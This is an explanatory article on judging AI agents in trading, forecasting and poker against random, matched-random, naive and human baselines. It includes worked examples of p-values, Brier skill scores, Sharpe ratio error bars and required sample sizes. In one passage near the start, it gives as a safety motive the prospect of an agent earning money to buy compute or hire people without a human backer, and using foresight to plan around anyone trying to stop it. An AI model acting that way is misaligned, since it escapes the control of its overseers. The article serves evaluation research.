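# Random and trivial baselines for judging AI agents in trading, forecasting and strategy games

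## Why can an AI agent with no skill look good?

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model, usually a large language model, to choose and carry out a series of actions toward a goal. Companies and researchers now test such agents at trading, at forecasting political and economic events, and at games such as poker. These domains are noisy, meaning that chance strongly affects each result, so one result is weak evidence of skill. An agent that chooses at random can win a contest, so rank alone isn't enough to tell whether an agent won by skill or by luck.

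To judge an agent in a noisy domain, we need a baseline, which is the score of a simple reference player. One such player chooses at random under the same rules and costs as the agent. The random baseline is the range of scores that random players reach.

AI agents have reportedly succeeded at all three kinds of task. In trading, eight JPMorgan Chase agents beat a traditional 60/40 portfolio of stocks and bonds in simulations on past data, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026). In forecasting, the technical report *AIA Forecaster* (2025) calls its system "indistinguishable from superforecasters", who are people with a record of exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments. In games, the poker program DeepStack played about 45,000 hands against 33 professionals. In the data that Cloud and Laber analysed in *Variance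 decompositions for extensive-form games* (2020), 23 of them lost to it on average.

Safety evaluators have reason to follow such claims because the ability to make money, forecast events and plan strategically could contribute to dangerous capabilities. An agent that reliably earned money could pay for computing power or hire people without a human backer. Good foresight would help an agent plan around the reactions of anyone trying to stop it, and skill at games with hidden information might carry over to bluffing and negotiation. But a high score is evidence of these abilities only if it reflects skill. NIST, the US standards body, notes that many AI evaluations lack the human or other non-AI baselines that readers need to interpret the results.

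### Skill, luck and shared conditions

A score is roughly the sum of three parts:

score = skill + shared conditions + luck

Skill is what the agent would add on average if it could repeat the task many times. Shared conditions, such as a rising market or an easy set of questions, help or hurt everyone who takes part. Luck is whatever remains, and it averages out to zero over many repetitions.

Conditions that all agents share, such as the difficulty of the questions, can affect an agent's score far more than its skill does. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) compared seven language models on forecasting questions and attributed 85.2% of the variation in their scores to the question and 0.5% to the model. The paper warns that seven models are too few to establish a general rule. But if the proportions are even roughly similar elsewhere, a weak forecaster with easy questions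 will outscore a strong one with hard questions. *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that ForecastBench, a benchmark that ranks human and AI forecasters, now adjusts its scores for question difficulty for this reason.

Putting all agents in the same market does not fully solve the problem, because an agent can lose less by betting less. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) replayed four episodes from a prediction market, an exchange for contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. A random agent lost 0.13% of its capital, while an agent running on a small language model lost 2.77%. The random agent lost less because it traded only 83 contracts, compared with the other agent's 2,077. Its loss per contract was slightly higher, at about 6 cents compared with 5.

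Luck can change an agent's return even when the agent and the market stay the same. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran the same models repeatedly over the same stretches of the US stock market. When two runs differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices, their returns differed by 5.2 percentage points on average. The gap between the best and worst models of 2026 was only 8.7 points.

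The deal is not the only source of luck in card games. Cloud and Laber estimated that the cards alone explained between 0% and 2% of the variation in profit per hand for most of DeepStack's opponents. They argue that this figure does not measure how much luck poker involves, because players also randomise their actions, and the cards affect profit through those actions. Rock-paper-scissors has no cards or dice, yet the result against a player who picks at random is pure luck.

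Some tasks depend on luck much more than others. Michael Mauboussin's continuum runs from roulette, which is all luck, to marathon running, which is all skill, according to a 2017 review of the book *The Success Equation*. A computer-checked mathematical proof lies near the marathon end. Almost every random string of symbols fails the check, so a single long proof that passes is strong evidence that whoever produced it can do that piece of mathematics (or had access to someone else's proof). A single profitable month of trading is much weaker evidence of skill. Ordinary AI benchmarks fall somewhere between. Even with a few thousand test items, a 2-point gap in accuracy between two models is often within the noise, according to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing such results.

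### A coin-flipper's record

Suppose an agent makes ten predictions about whether the market will go up or down, and gets seven right. The natural way to judge this result is to compare it with that of someone who flips a fair coin for each prediction.

When a coin-flipper makes ten calls, there are 1,024 equally likely sequences of right and wrong. Of these, 176 have at least seven right: 120 have exactly seven, 45 have eight, 10 have nine, and one has all ten. About 17% of coin-flippers, or one in six, will therefore do at least as well as an agent that gets seven right. The chance that a coin-flipper gets at least 70 right out of 100, the same percentage, is only about 0.004%, or one in 25,000.

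The null distribution lists every score an agent with no skill could get, with the probability of each. The 17% and the 0.004% are p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a particular statistical model, here coin-flipping, is correct.

A p-value is the probability that an agent with no skill would do at least this well, not the probability that the agent was merely lucky. Wasserstein and Lazar, in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, list this confusion among the main misreadings. Imagine 1,000 agents, of which 990 flip coins and 10 have a true accuracy of 70%. About 170 of the coin-flippers will get at least seven of ten calls right, and so will six or seven of the skilled agents. The p-value of such a record is 17%, yet some 96% of the agents that achieve it are coin-flippers. That share depends on how common skill is among the agents, which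 a p-value doesn't measure. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found widespread misreadings in every group, including people with substantial statistical training.

A score of 70% separates an agent from a coin-flipper after 100 calls but not after ten, because the standard error shrinks as the number of calls grows. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured average and the true one. For a coin-flipper's share of correct calls, it is √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), where n is the number of calls. With ten calls it is about 16 percentage points, so a score of 70% is little more than one standard error above 50%. With 100 calls it is 5 points, so the same score is four standard errors above 50%.

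A confidence interval gives a range for the agent's true accuracy. If the agent is right 7 times out of 10, the 95% interval is roughly 35% to 93%, so the agent could be worse than a coin flip or excellent. If it is right 70 times out of 100, the interval narrows to 60% to 79%. Across many valid studies, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that this 95% describes the long run of intervals, not any single one.

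Short records produce extreme averages in both directions. Among the professionals who played DeepStack, the best average profit, 1,122 per hand, came from a player with just 32 hands, and the worst result, an average loss of 729, came from a player with seven. Based on the variance that Cloud and Laber report, the standard error for the best average is about 894, nearly as large as the profit. Another player averaged 51 per hand over 3,001 hands, with a standard error of about 29. That record is stronger evidence of skill, though its 95% interval just includes zero.

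All these calculations rest on assumptions beyond the absence of skill. The coin-flip model treats the calls as independent, but stocks tend to rise and fall together, so an agent that says "up" for ten stocks on the same morning has made closer to one call than ten. Greenland and colleagues point out that a p-value tests all the assumptions at once, so a tiny one may mean that the agent is skilled or that another assumption is wrong. A large p-value does not prove a lack of skill either. A coin might get seven out of ten calls right, but so might an agent with 80% accuracy.

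### Scores for forecasts and portfolios

Most forecasters give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, so researchers need a score that rewards good probabilities. They usually use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. One question in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) was whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 would exceed 0.6%. A forecast of 80% would score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the answer is yes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is no. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

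A forecaster gets the best Brier score on average by reporting an honest belief, but an overconfident forecaster may score better on a single question. If an event with a true probability of 70% happens, a forecaster who said 70% scores 0.09 and one who said 90% scores 0.01, where lower is better. The overconfident forecaster therefore wins seven times out of ten, but has a worse average over many such questions, 0.25 against 0.21.

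Much of the score also depends on how difficult the questions are. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) splits the average Brier score into a base score, which reflects how uncertain the events are, and a part that depends on how the forecasts differ from the overall frequency of events. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a forecaster who knows only the base rate b, meaning how often such events happen, can expect a score of b(1 − b). That is 0.25 for events that happen half the time and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. A Brier score of 0.05 may therefore look superb even though the forecaster knew only that the events were unlikely.

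Trading needs its own measures. To illustrate them, suppose a portfolio returns 12% in a year when Treasury bills, the standard safe investment, pay 4% and the stock market returns 14%.

The Sharpe ratio is the return above that of a safe investment, divided by its volatility, which measures how widely that excess return swings. If a trader earns 12%, the safe investment earns 4%, and the volatility is 16%, the ratio is (12 − 4) / 16 = 0.5. A trader who doubles the excess return by taking twice the risk has the same ratio.

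Market exposure, or beta, measures how much a portfolio tends to rise or fall with the market. A portfolio with a beta of 0.6 tends to move 0.6% when the market moves 1%. Alpha is the return left after subtracting what that exposure would have earned. Suppose this portfolio returned 12% in a year when the market returned 14% and the risk-free rate was 4%. Its alpha is (12 − 4) − 0.6 × (14 − 4) = 2 percentage points, even though it trailed the market. A portfolio with a beta of 1.5 that returned 17% in the same year beat the market by three points, but its alpha is (17 − 4) − 1.5 × (14 − 4) = −2 percentage points.

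Researchers also subtract the returns of common investment styles. Wang does this for company size, growth stocks and recent winners, and *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar split for Chinese stocks. The remaining return, called alpha, is a better measure of skill than the raw return. It still contains luck, so it needs a standard error like any other average.

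### Four sources of a good score

An agent's high score in a noisy domain can come from four sources, often several at once. The first is skill, and the second is luck, as when someone guesses a series of coin flips correctly.

The third reason is that only the winners may be reported. If a hundred people each make ten yes-or-no predictions by flipping a coin, about 17 will get at least seven right, and anyone who hears only about those 17 will think they are skilled. People can select agents, prompts and test periods in the same way before they publish a result.

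The fourth reason is help unrelated to the agent's judgment. A rising market helps anyone who holds stocks, and subtracting the return from market exposure removes most of that gain. Leaked information is harder to detect. Wang tested a simple rule that bought a stock after a headline about good earnings or a raised outlook, and bet against the stock after bad news. In a backtest (a test on past data) that matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. But 178 of the headlines had come out after the market closed, so the rule traded on them at prices from before the news. When the rule could use each headline only after its publication and traded at the next market opening, it lost 0.067% per trade.

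The leak can also come from what a language model learned in training. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna no data and asked it how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, before its training ended. It got the direction right 75% of the time, while always guessing the more common direction would have been right 53% of the time.

More data makes a lucky result less likely, but it doesn't correct a leak. Over ten times as many trades, the headline rule's false profit would have a smaller standard error and p-value, so it would look more convincing.

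## Which baseline should an agent have to beat?

An agent that beats a coin-flipper may still do worse than an index fund. Beating each baseline rules out one simple explanation for a good score, so the choice of baseline determines what the result means. The table starts with baselines that rule out very little.

| Baseline | Example | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random player | Forecasting a random number between 0% and 100% | Anyone can score this well by guessing |
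| Doing nothing | Keeping all the money in cash | The task rewards inaction |
| Matched random player | Buying a random stock from the same sector, on the same day and with the same stake | The day, sector or stake produced the gain |
| Naive strategy | Holding an index fund, or always forecasting the base rate | A fixed rule would have done as well |
| Strong public reference | Copying the price on a prediction market | The agent repeated what anyone could look up |
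| Human groups | Members of the public, then professionals, then superforecasters | Ability that is common in that group was enough |

The baselines further down are not always harder to beat. In the four episodes of *PredictionMarketBench*, the random agent and the language-model agent both lost money, so an agent that never traded would have beaten both. A naive strategy that bought contracts when their price fell unusually far below its recent average, and sold after unusually large rises, earned 1.67%. But $64 of its $67 profit came from a single episode about the price of Bitcoin, so its lead could easily be luck.

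### Passing a test by doing nothing

An agent can sometimes pass a large part of a test without acting. In tau-bench, an agent plays a customer-service worker for an airline or a shop. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that a program returning empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. The tasks it passes are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer might ask to change a ticket that does not allow changes. A run passes on these tasks if the agent leaves the booking records unchanged, which an empty response always does. On the airline tasks, the do-nothing program outscored an agent built on GPT-4o, which passed 35%.

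Several later models also scored below 38%. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) gives results for 14 models on 50 of the airline tasks, including 20% for OpenAI's o3, 30% for GPT-5 and 54% for Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5's 30% could consist of real bookings, impossible requests that it rightly refused, or a mixture. The total doesn't show which, so it doesn't mean that GPT-5 was worse at customer service than an empty reply.

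The do-nothing score also makes 54% look less impressive. If 19 of the 50 tasks (38%) were impossible, 31 were possible. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 27 tasks. If it passed all 19 impossible ones, it completed only eight of the 31 that required it to do something. Customer service involves less luck than trading, but readers of any score need to know what an idle agent would have got.

### The matched random baseline

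A random player is a poor comparison if it takes much less risk than the agent, as the random agent in *PredictionMarketBench* did by trading so little. A matched random baseline avoids this problem by keeping some of the agent's choices and randomising the rest. The idea comes from investing and dates back to at least 1965, according to Burns Statistics' *Random Portfolios* (2009). Burns (2004), in *Performance Measurement via Random Portfolios*, proposed judging fund managers against random portfolios that obey the same constraints as the manager. In R-bloggers' *Not fooled by randomness* (2012), the random player starts with the fund's holdings and trades about as much as the fund does.

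Suppose an agent bought 40 stocks over a year and held each for a month. To find out whether it is good at picking companies, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Record the date, stake and sector of each purchase. On 3 March, for example, the agent put $5,000 into an oil company.
2. Replace the company with a random one from the same sector, and keep everything else. The random player now puts $5,000 into some energy company on 3 March and sells it a month later.
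3. Do the same for the other 39 purchases, subtract the same trading costs, and work out the total return. This is the result of one random player.
4. Repeat the procedure 1,000 times. The 1,000 returns approximate the null distribution for an agent with no skill at picking companies.
5. Count how many of the random players the agent beat.

If the agent beat 930 of 1,000 random players, it is at the 93rd percentile. The p-value is (70 + 1) / (1,000 + 1), or about 7%. The extra one in each count is the agent itself, which would be equivalent to another random player if it had no skill.

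Running 100,000 random players instead of 1,000 would make the percentile more precise, but it would not add evidence about the agent, which made only 40 purchases in one market in one year.

The test measures different things depending on which of the agent's choices the baseline keeps fixed. Suppose an agent buys energy stocks just before an oil rally, and its picks rise 10%, matching the average energy stock, while the whole market rises 2%. The agent would rank near the middle against random energy stocks. It would probably rank near the top against random stocks from any sector, because that comparison also measures its choice of sector. Both results are correct. In Wang's tests of trading agents, the average portfolio was at the 48th percentile against stocks from the same sector and at the 55th against stocks from any sector.

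Researchers can test other choices in the same way. They can keep the agent's stocks and stakes but shuffle the dates to test its timing, or keep the stocks and dates but shuffle the stakes to test whether it bet more on its better picks. The baseline must randomize at least one choice that could reflect skill, because a baseline that copied all of the agent's choices would always tie with it.

This method can find skill that a comparison of investors' returns after fees would miss. The journal article *Not fooled by randomness* (2014), which has the same title as the blog post, compared US stock funds with randomly trading portfolios. It found evidence of skill in a few managers, but their funds' fees and expenses used up the value they added.

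### A forecasting example

Suppose 30% of the questions in a forecasting test resolve yes, and a forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.20, where lower is better. How good that score is depends on the baseline.

A player who answers each question with a random number between 0% and 100% scores 0.333 on average, whatever the share of yes answers, because the average squared distance from a random number to either 0 or 1 is one third. A player who flips a coin and answers either 0% or 100% does worse, at 0.5, so researchers should state what they mean by "random". Always saying 50% scores 0.25, and always saying 30%, the base rate, scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

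The forecaster beats all three, but by very different margins. A skill score expresses the margin as a share of the baseline's score:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

A perfect forecaster has a skill score of 1, one who matches the baseline has 0, and one who does worse has a negative score.

| Baseline | Baseline's Brier score | Skill score of a forecaster at 0.20 |
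|---|---|---|
| Random number | 0.333 | 0.40 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Always 30% | 0.21 | 0.05 |

A developer could truthfully advertise this forecaster as 40% better than chance, but someone who knew only how often such questions resolve yes would get most of that improvement.

The 30% baseline has a small unfair advantage because it uses the exact share of yes answers, which nobody knows until the questions resolve. A player who estimated that share from earlier questions and always said 40% would score 0.22, and the forecaster's skill score against that player would be 0.09. Researchers should say whether they took the base rate from past questions or from the test itself.

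The matched random method works for forecasts too. Suppose our forecaster said 20% on half of the questions and 40% on the other half, and events in each group happened exactly that often. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.20. If we shuffle the same forecasts at random among the questions, the average score rises to 0.22. Shuffling keeps the same probabilities, so the difference of 0.02 comes from knowing which questions deserved the higher number.

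If a question has a prediction market, the market price is usually a much harder baseline to beat than the base rate, because it combines the information of many traders. An agent can also score well by copying the price, as it could on ForecastBench's market questions. To beat the price, an agent needs information or judgment that the traders lacked.

### Naive strategies that are hard to beat

Some simple rules have outperformed sophisticated methods for decades. One is to divide money equally among all available assets. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared this rule with 14 models that calculate an optimal portfolio from past returns. Across seven datasets, none of the models consistently had a better Sharpe ratio than equal weights.

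The models fail because they have to estimate too much from too little data. To choose among 25 assets, the standard method needs 25 average returns, 25 volatilities and 300 correlations. If an asset did well by luck in the past, the method puts too much money into it. DeMiguel and his co-authors calculated that the method would need around 250 years of monthly data to outperform equal weights with 25 assets, and about 500 years with 50.

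*The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the comparison with data up to 2023. On a set of US industry portfolios, the standard method had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.55 when it was fitted to the same returns it was judged on. When it was fitted only to the previous ten years, its ratio fell to 0.06, while equal weights had 0.22. More strategies beat equal weights than in the original study, some by a lot. On one dataset, the standard method reached 0.42, compared with 0.19 for equal weights. But no strategy was significantly better on every dataset, so an investor would have had to know in advance where each would work.

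In currency markets, the naive forecast is that the exchange rate will stay where it is. Economists call this the random walk forecast, because if a rate moves at random, its current value is the best guess of its future value. Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, tested it against the leading economic models of the time. They forecast the dollar's rate against the pound, the mark, the yen and a basket of currencies, from one to twelve months ahead, and re-estimated the models every month as new data arrived. The random walk did as well as any of the models, even though they were given the true future values of variables such as interest rates and the money supply, which no real forecaster could have known.

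These results set a minimum standard for AI agents. If an agent manages a portfolio of 25 stocks, its developer should report what equal amounts of money in each of those stocks would have earned. This baseline takes almost no work to calculate, and it accounts for which stocks the agent was allowed to buy more directly than any outside index does.

### Beating the average human

In trading, "better than the average human" is a weak claim because the average human loses to naive strategies. The M6 competition tested this on live markets for a year from March 2022, with $300,000 in prizes. Every four weeks, teams could submit new forecasts and a new portfolio for 50 US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds. They forecast how likely each asset was to finish in the top fifth of the 100, the second fifth, and so on. The forecasting benchmark gave every asset a 20% chance of finishing in each fifth,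 and the investment benchmark held equal amounts of all 100.

*The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) reports results for the 163 teams that took part from the beginning. Of these, 23.3% beat the forecasting benchmark, 28.8% beat the investment benchmark, and 6.7% beat both. No team beat the investment benchmark in all 12 months. An AI agent that bought equal amounts of every asset and did nothing more than rebalance would have finished about 48th in the investment contest, and could have claimed to match or beat 71% of human teams.

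Thirty-nine of the 163 teams submitted one set of forecasts and investments at the start and never updated it. An average over everyone who enters a contest therefore partly measures how many people lose interest. Makridakis and his co-authors also point out that separating skill from luck would take much longer than a year.

Most professional fund managers also trail an index. *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) reports that 79% of active funds that invest in large US companies trailed the S&P 500 in 2025, and 67% trailed it in the first half of 2026. Fees are only part of the reason, because 67% of institutional accounts in this category trailed the index in 2025 even before fees, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025*. Over ten years, 75% of active funds trailed passive ones, according to Morningstar figures reported in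 InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026*. Among funds that buy large, fast-growing US companies, only 5% both survived the decade and beat their passive benchmark. An AI agent could therefore outperform the typical professional and still earn its clients less than a cheap index fund.

The average human is a more useful baseline when the people tested are good at the task, so readers need to know who they were. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help with chemical or biological weapons, asks developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications and the recruitment method. It also warns that a small group gives a noisy baseline. In trading, for example, a handful of professionals with one month of results each would give an especially noisy one.

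### When a baseline is too strong

A very strong baseline can hide an agent's skill. An agent that fails to beat the market price may still forecast the events well, because the price already reflects most of the available information.

Engel, Mark and West (2008) argue in *Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think* that failing to beat a random walk, which forecasts no change, is poor evidence against an exchange rate model. In the standard models, today's rate depends mainly on what people expect to happen to the economy over many years. The rate moves when news changes those expectations, and nobody can predict the news, so even a correct model would forecast little better than the random walk.

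They also propose judging the models in other ways, such as by whether exchange rates respond to economic news as the models predict. They found that the models beat the random walk when they pooled data from many countries and forecast four years ahead, though they warn that this success may not last. Engel and Wu (2024) later found, in *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, that a model of the dollar fitted the data poorly from the 1970s to the early 1990s but has fitted increasingly well since. Fitting past data well is weaker evidence for a model than forecasting well, because a model with enough variables can fit the past by chance.

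The earlier example of the forecaster who scored 0.20 shows the same problem. If half of the events truly had a 20% chance and half had a 40% chance, 0.20 is the best average score anyone could expect without knowing the outcomes. The skill score of 0.05 is then the highest any forecaster could expect on those questions, even though the scale goes up to 1.

As a baseline, a market index can be too strong in some years and too weak in others. *Malkiel's monkeys* (Dumontier and Serfaty, 2026) simulated 10,000 equally weighted portfolios of 30 stocks, chosen at random each year from the 500 largest US companies. In 2009, the median portfolio beat the market by 22.1 percentage points. In 2025, it trailed by 11.3 points, and only 3% of the portfolios beat the market. The random portfolios held less of the very largest companies than the index did, which helped in 2009, when smaller companies were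 recovering from the financial crisis, and hurt in 2025, when a few giants produced most of the market's gains.

By this standard, the fund managers of 2025 look better, since about 79% of them trailed the index, compared with 97% of the random portfolios. But those portfolios were equally weighted, which makes them a poor match for funds that put more money into bigger companies. When Dumontier and Serfaty weighted their random portfolios by company size, the median shortfall in 2025 was only 3.5 points. Both work for an asset manager, which benefits if active managers look skilled. Their proposed test is also too generous, because they would call a manager skilled for beating the median random portfolio, which half of all random portfolios do by definition. A manager would have to be near the top of the random range to make luck an unlikely explanation.

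The best reply to the objection is to report several baselines together. If an agent beats matched random players but trails the index, it may be good at picking stocks from a group that did badly. If it beats the index but not the matched players, it probably gained from the kind of stocks it held. If a forecasting agent scores worse than the market price, but averaging its forecast with the price scores better than the price alone, the forecast adds information that the price had not captured. An investor deciding where to put money should still care most about the index after fees, because they could buy an index fund instead.

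Zhu, Jin and colleagues include baseline comparisons in their checklist for builders of AI agent benchmarks. None of the ten benchmarks they assessed met all of the checklist's reporting items. Researchers should also choose baselines before they see the results, because otherwise they could leave out any that the agent failed to beat.

*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose which experiments to run, has a weak and a strong baseline for every task. The weak one is a deliberately poor submission that any serious attempt should beat. The strong one is the best result from at least two human experts, who all had the same computing budget and AI coding assistant. Comparing a score with both baselines is more informative than comparing it with either alone. But the best of several attempts is a higher bar than a typical expert's work, and in a noisy domain it also reflects that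 expert's good luck.

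## How long a record does it take to tell skill from luck?

A score of 70% is weak evidence of skill after ten market calls but strong evidence after 100. A researcher planning a test has to start with the smallest edge worth finding and work out how many calls, forecasts, hands or years it would take to detect it.

### The 2.8 rule

Suppose an agent's lead over a baseline has a true average of d and a standard deviation of s across single results. The average lead measured over n independent results has a standard error of s/√n. Under the usual two-sided 5% test, this measured lead is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.

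If the true lead were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured lead would fall short of that line half the time, and the test would miss a real edge as often as it found one. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For that, the true lead must be another 0.84 standard errors above the line, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its average. The two numbers add up to 2.8, so:

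d = 2.8 × s / √n, or n = (2.8 × s / d)²

For a coin-flipper's calls, s is 0.5. An agent with a true accuracy of 70% beats the coin by 0.2, so it needs about (2.8 × 0.5 / 0.2)² = 49 calls. Halving that edge quadruples the number of calls needed, so an agent with a true accuracy of 55% needs 784, and one with 51% needs 19,600.

Poker needs long records because results vary so much from hand to hand. The DeepStack opponent who averaged 51 per hand over 3,001 hands had a standard error of about 29, which implies a standard deviation of nearly 1,600 per hand. If 51 were that player's true edge, a match would need about 7,600 hands to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Poker researchers can reduce that number by first subtracting some of the luck from the results.

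The required sample doubles when the agent is compared with an equally noisy opponent on a separate test, because both scores then contain luck. Telling apart two language models with true accuracies of 70% and 72% would take about 8,100 separate questions for each model. *evalci* includes a calculator for this. If both models answer the same questions, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing them question by question. A hard question lowers both scores, so much of its effect disappears from the difference. If the two sets of scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, this pairing halves the number of questions needed.

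### Decades of returns

In trading, the Sharpe ratio already contains both the edge and the noise. Dividing the average excess return by its standard error gives the t-statistic, which for independent yearly returns is:

t = annual Sharpe ratio × √years

The t-statistic of a trading record is its annual Sharpe ratio multiplied by the square root of its length in years. Benhamou, Saltiel and colleagues (2019) note in *Testing Sharpe ratio* that this statistic follows Student's t distribution if returns are independent and normal. That distribution is close to normal except in short samples. Setting t to 2.8 gives the length of record needed, (2.8 / Sharpe ratio)² years.

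| True annual Sharpe ratio | Years needed for 80% power | Chance of a significant result after one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31 | 8% | 20% |
| 1 | 8 | 17% | 61% |
| 2 | 2 | 52% | 99% |

An agent with no skill has a 5% chance of a significant result, so a one-year test barely separates it from an agent with a true ratio of 0.5. A short test also exaggerates the skill of the agents that pass it. After one year, only a measured ratio of about 2 or more is significant, so an agent with a true ratio of 1 passes only if its measured ratio is at least about double its true one.

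Recording returns daily instead of monthly doesn't shorten the record needed to tell skill from luck. A year has about 252 trading days, but the daily Sharpe ratio is smaller than the annual one by a factor of √252, and the two effects cancel. Daily data do give a better estimate of volatility, but the average return, which is harder to estimate, depends on the portfolio's starting and ending values and the number of years between them.

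Some well-known investment styles have not passed this test after generations. *Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio* reports a Sharpe ratio of 0.14, with a standard error of 0.10, for holding small companies and betting against large ones. A standard error that small takes roughly a century of returns, and the ratio still isn't significant at the 5% level. If the true ratio is 0.14, the 2.8 rule requires 400 years of returns.

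All these figures are for beating a safe investment such as Treasury bills. Testing whether an agent beats the market requires estimating its alpha. In Wang's tests of trading agents, the alpha estimate for a typical run of about a year had a standard error of 7.2 percentage points a year. An agent would need a true alpha of about 20% a year for such a test to have 80% power. If its true alpha were 2% a year, which is a good result for a fund, reaching the same power would take about 100 years at the same level of noise. Few developers keep an AI agent unchanged for even two years.

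### Error bars for a Sharpe ratio

Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, worked out how accurately a record measures the ratio. If returns are independent and normal, the standard error is approximately:

√((1 + SR² / 2) / n)

Here SR is the ratio for one period, such as a day, and n is the number of periods. For a year of daily returns, the SR² term is tiny and the standard error of the annual ratio is about 1. The 95% interval is therefore about 3.9 wide, almost regardless of how the agent traded. Wang estimated the intervals for 26 one-year entries by resampling their daily returns, and the median width was also 3.9. An agent with a measured ratio of 1.5 could have a true ratio of −0.5, meaning it would be expected to earn less than Treasury bills, or of 3.5, which would be extraordinary.

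Real returns are seldom normal, and the correction can be large. A fund that sells insurance against market crashes earns a little in most months and occasionally loses a lot. Its returns have negative skewness, meaning that the extreme results are mostly losses, and high excess kurtosis, meaning that extreme results are more common than in a normal distribution. The general formula in *Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio* replaces the part in the inner brackets with:

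1 − SR × skewness + SR² × (excess kurtosis + 2) / 4

Suppose such a fund has five years of monthly returns, an annual ratio of 2, a skewness of −2 and an excess kurtosis of 10. The simple formula gives a 95% interval of about 1.1 to 2.9, and the general one gives 0.4 to 3.6. Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because five years may not include a crash, in which case the record would understate the negative skewness. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) derives a further correction for volatility that comes in bursts, as it does in most markets.

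A different error arises when one month's return resembles the last, as can happen when a fund holds assets that rarely trade and their recorded prices lag behind their true value. Analysts often annualize a monthly Sharpe ratio by multiplying it by √12, which is correct only if monthly returns are uncorrelated. If each month's return has a correlation of 0.2 with the previous month's, and the correlation fades as the months get further apart, an annual ratio calculated this way as 1 is really 0.83. The record needed to detect it rises from about 8 years to 11. Lo found that this mistake could overstate a hedge fund's annual ratio by as much as 65%, and that correcting it dramatically changed the ranking of funds.

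*Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) lists five recurring errors in how investors use the Sharpe ratio. One is ignoring statistical power and the minimum length of a record.

### Hundreds of forecasts

Forecasters can collect evidence faster than traders because they can answer hundreds of questions at once, but each answer carries little information. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that a forecast is a probability, while the event either happens or doesn't. So it takes many questions to tell a good forecast of 70% from a poor one of 60%.

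The 2.8 rule gives the number of questions needed to tell two forecasters apart. Suppose every event has a true probability of 70%, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.07 when an event happens and worse by 0.13 when it doesn't. The average lead is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01, and the standard deviation of the lead is about 0.092. Detecting this lead with 80% power takes (2.8 × 0.092 / 0.01)², or about 660 questions, even though the second forecaster is off by ten percentage points on every question.

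In spring 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of AI bots with a team of professional forecasters on 99 questions. Its head-to-head score measures one team's accuracy against the other's, with zero meaning the two were equally accurate. The bots scored −1.25 on average, slightly worse than the professionals, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37.

We can use that interval to calculate how sensitive the contest was. Half the interval's width is 3.62. For 99 questions, a 95% interval extends 1.98 standard errors to each side, so the standard error is 3.62 / 1.98 = 1.83. Multiplying by √99 gives a standard deviation of about 18.2 points per question. By the 2.8 rule, a contest with 99 questions can reliably detect a gap of 2.8 × 1.83, or about 5 points.

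If the true gap were 1.25 points, detecting it would take (2.8 × 18.2 / 1.25)², or about 1,660 questions. That is nearly 17 tournaments of the same size, and the bots would be different programs long before the last one. The observed gap is a poor guide for planning, because the true gap could be three times as large or have the opposite sign. Organisers should instead choose the smallest gap that would matter to them and calculate the number of questions from that.

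They also need a realistic standard deviation, which varies between contests. In Metaculus's previous comparison, in 2025, the interval implies a standard deviation of about 42 points, more than twice as large. With that standard deviation, a 93-question contest could reliably detect only gaps of about 12 points or more. One likely reason for the difference between contests is that scores differ less when the two teams' forecasts are more alike. Small gaps between similar forecasters are therefore somewhat easier to detect than the 2025 contest would suggest.

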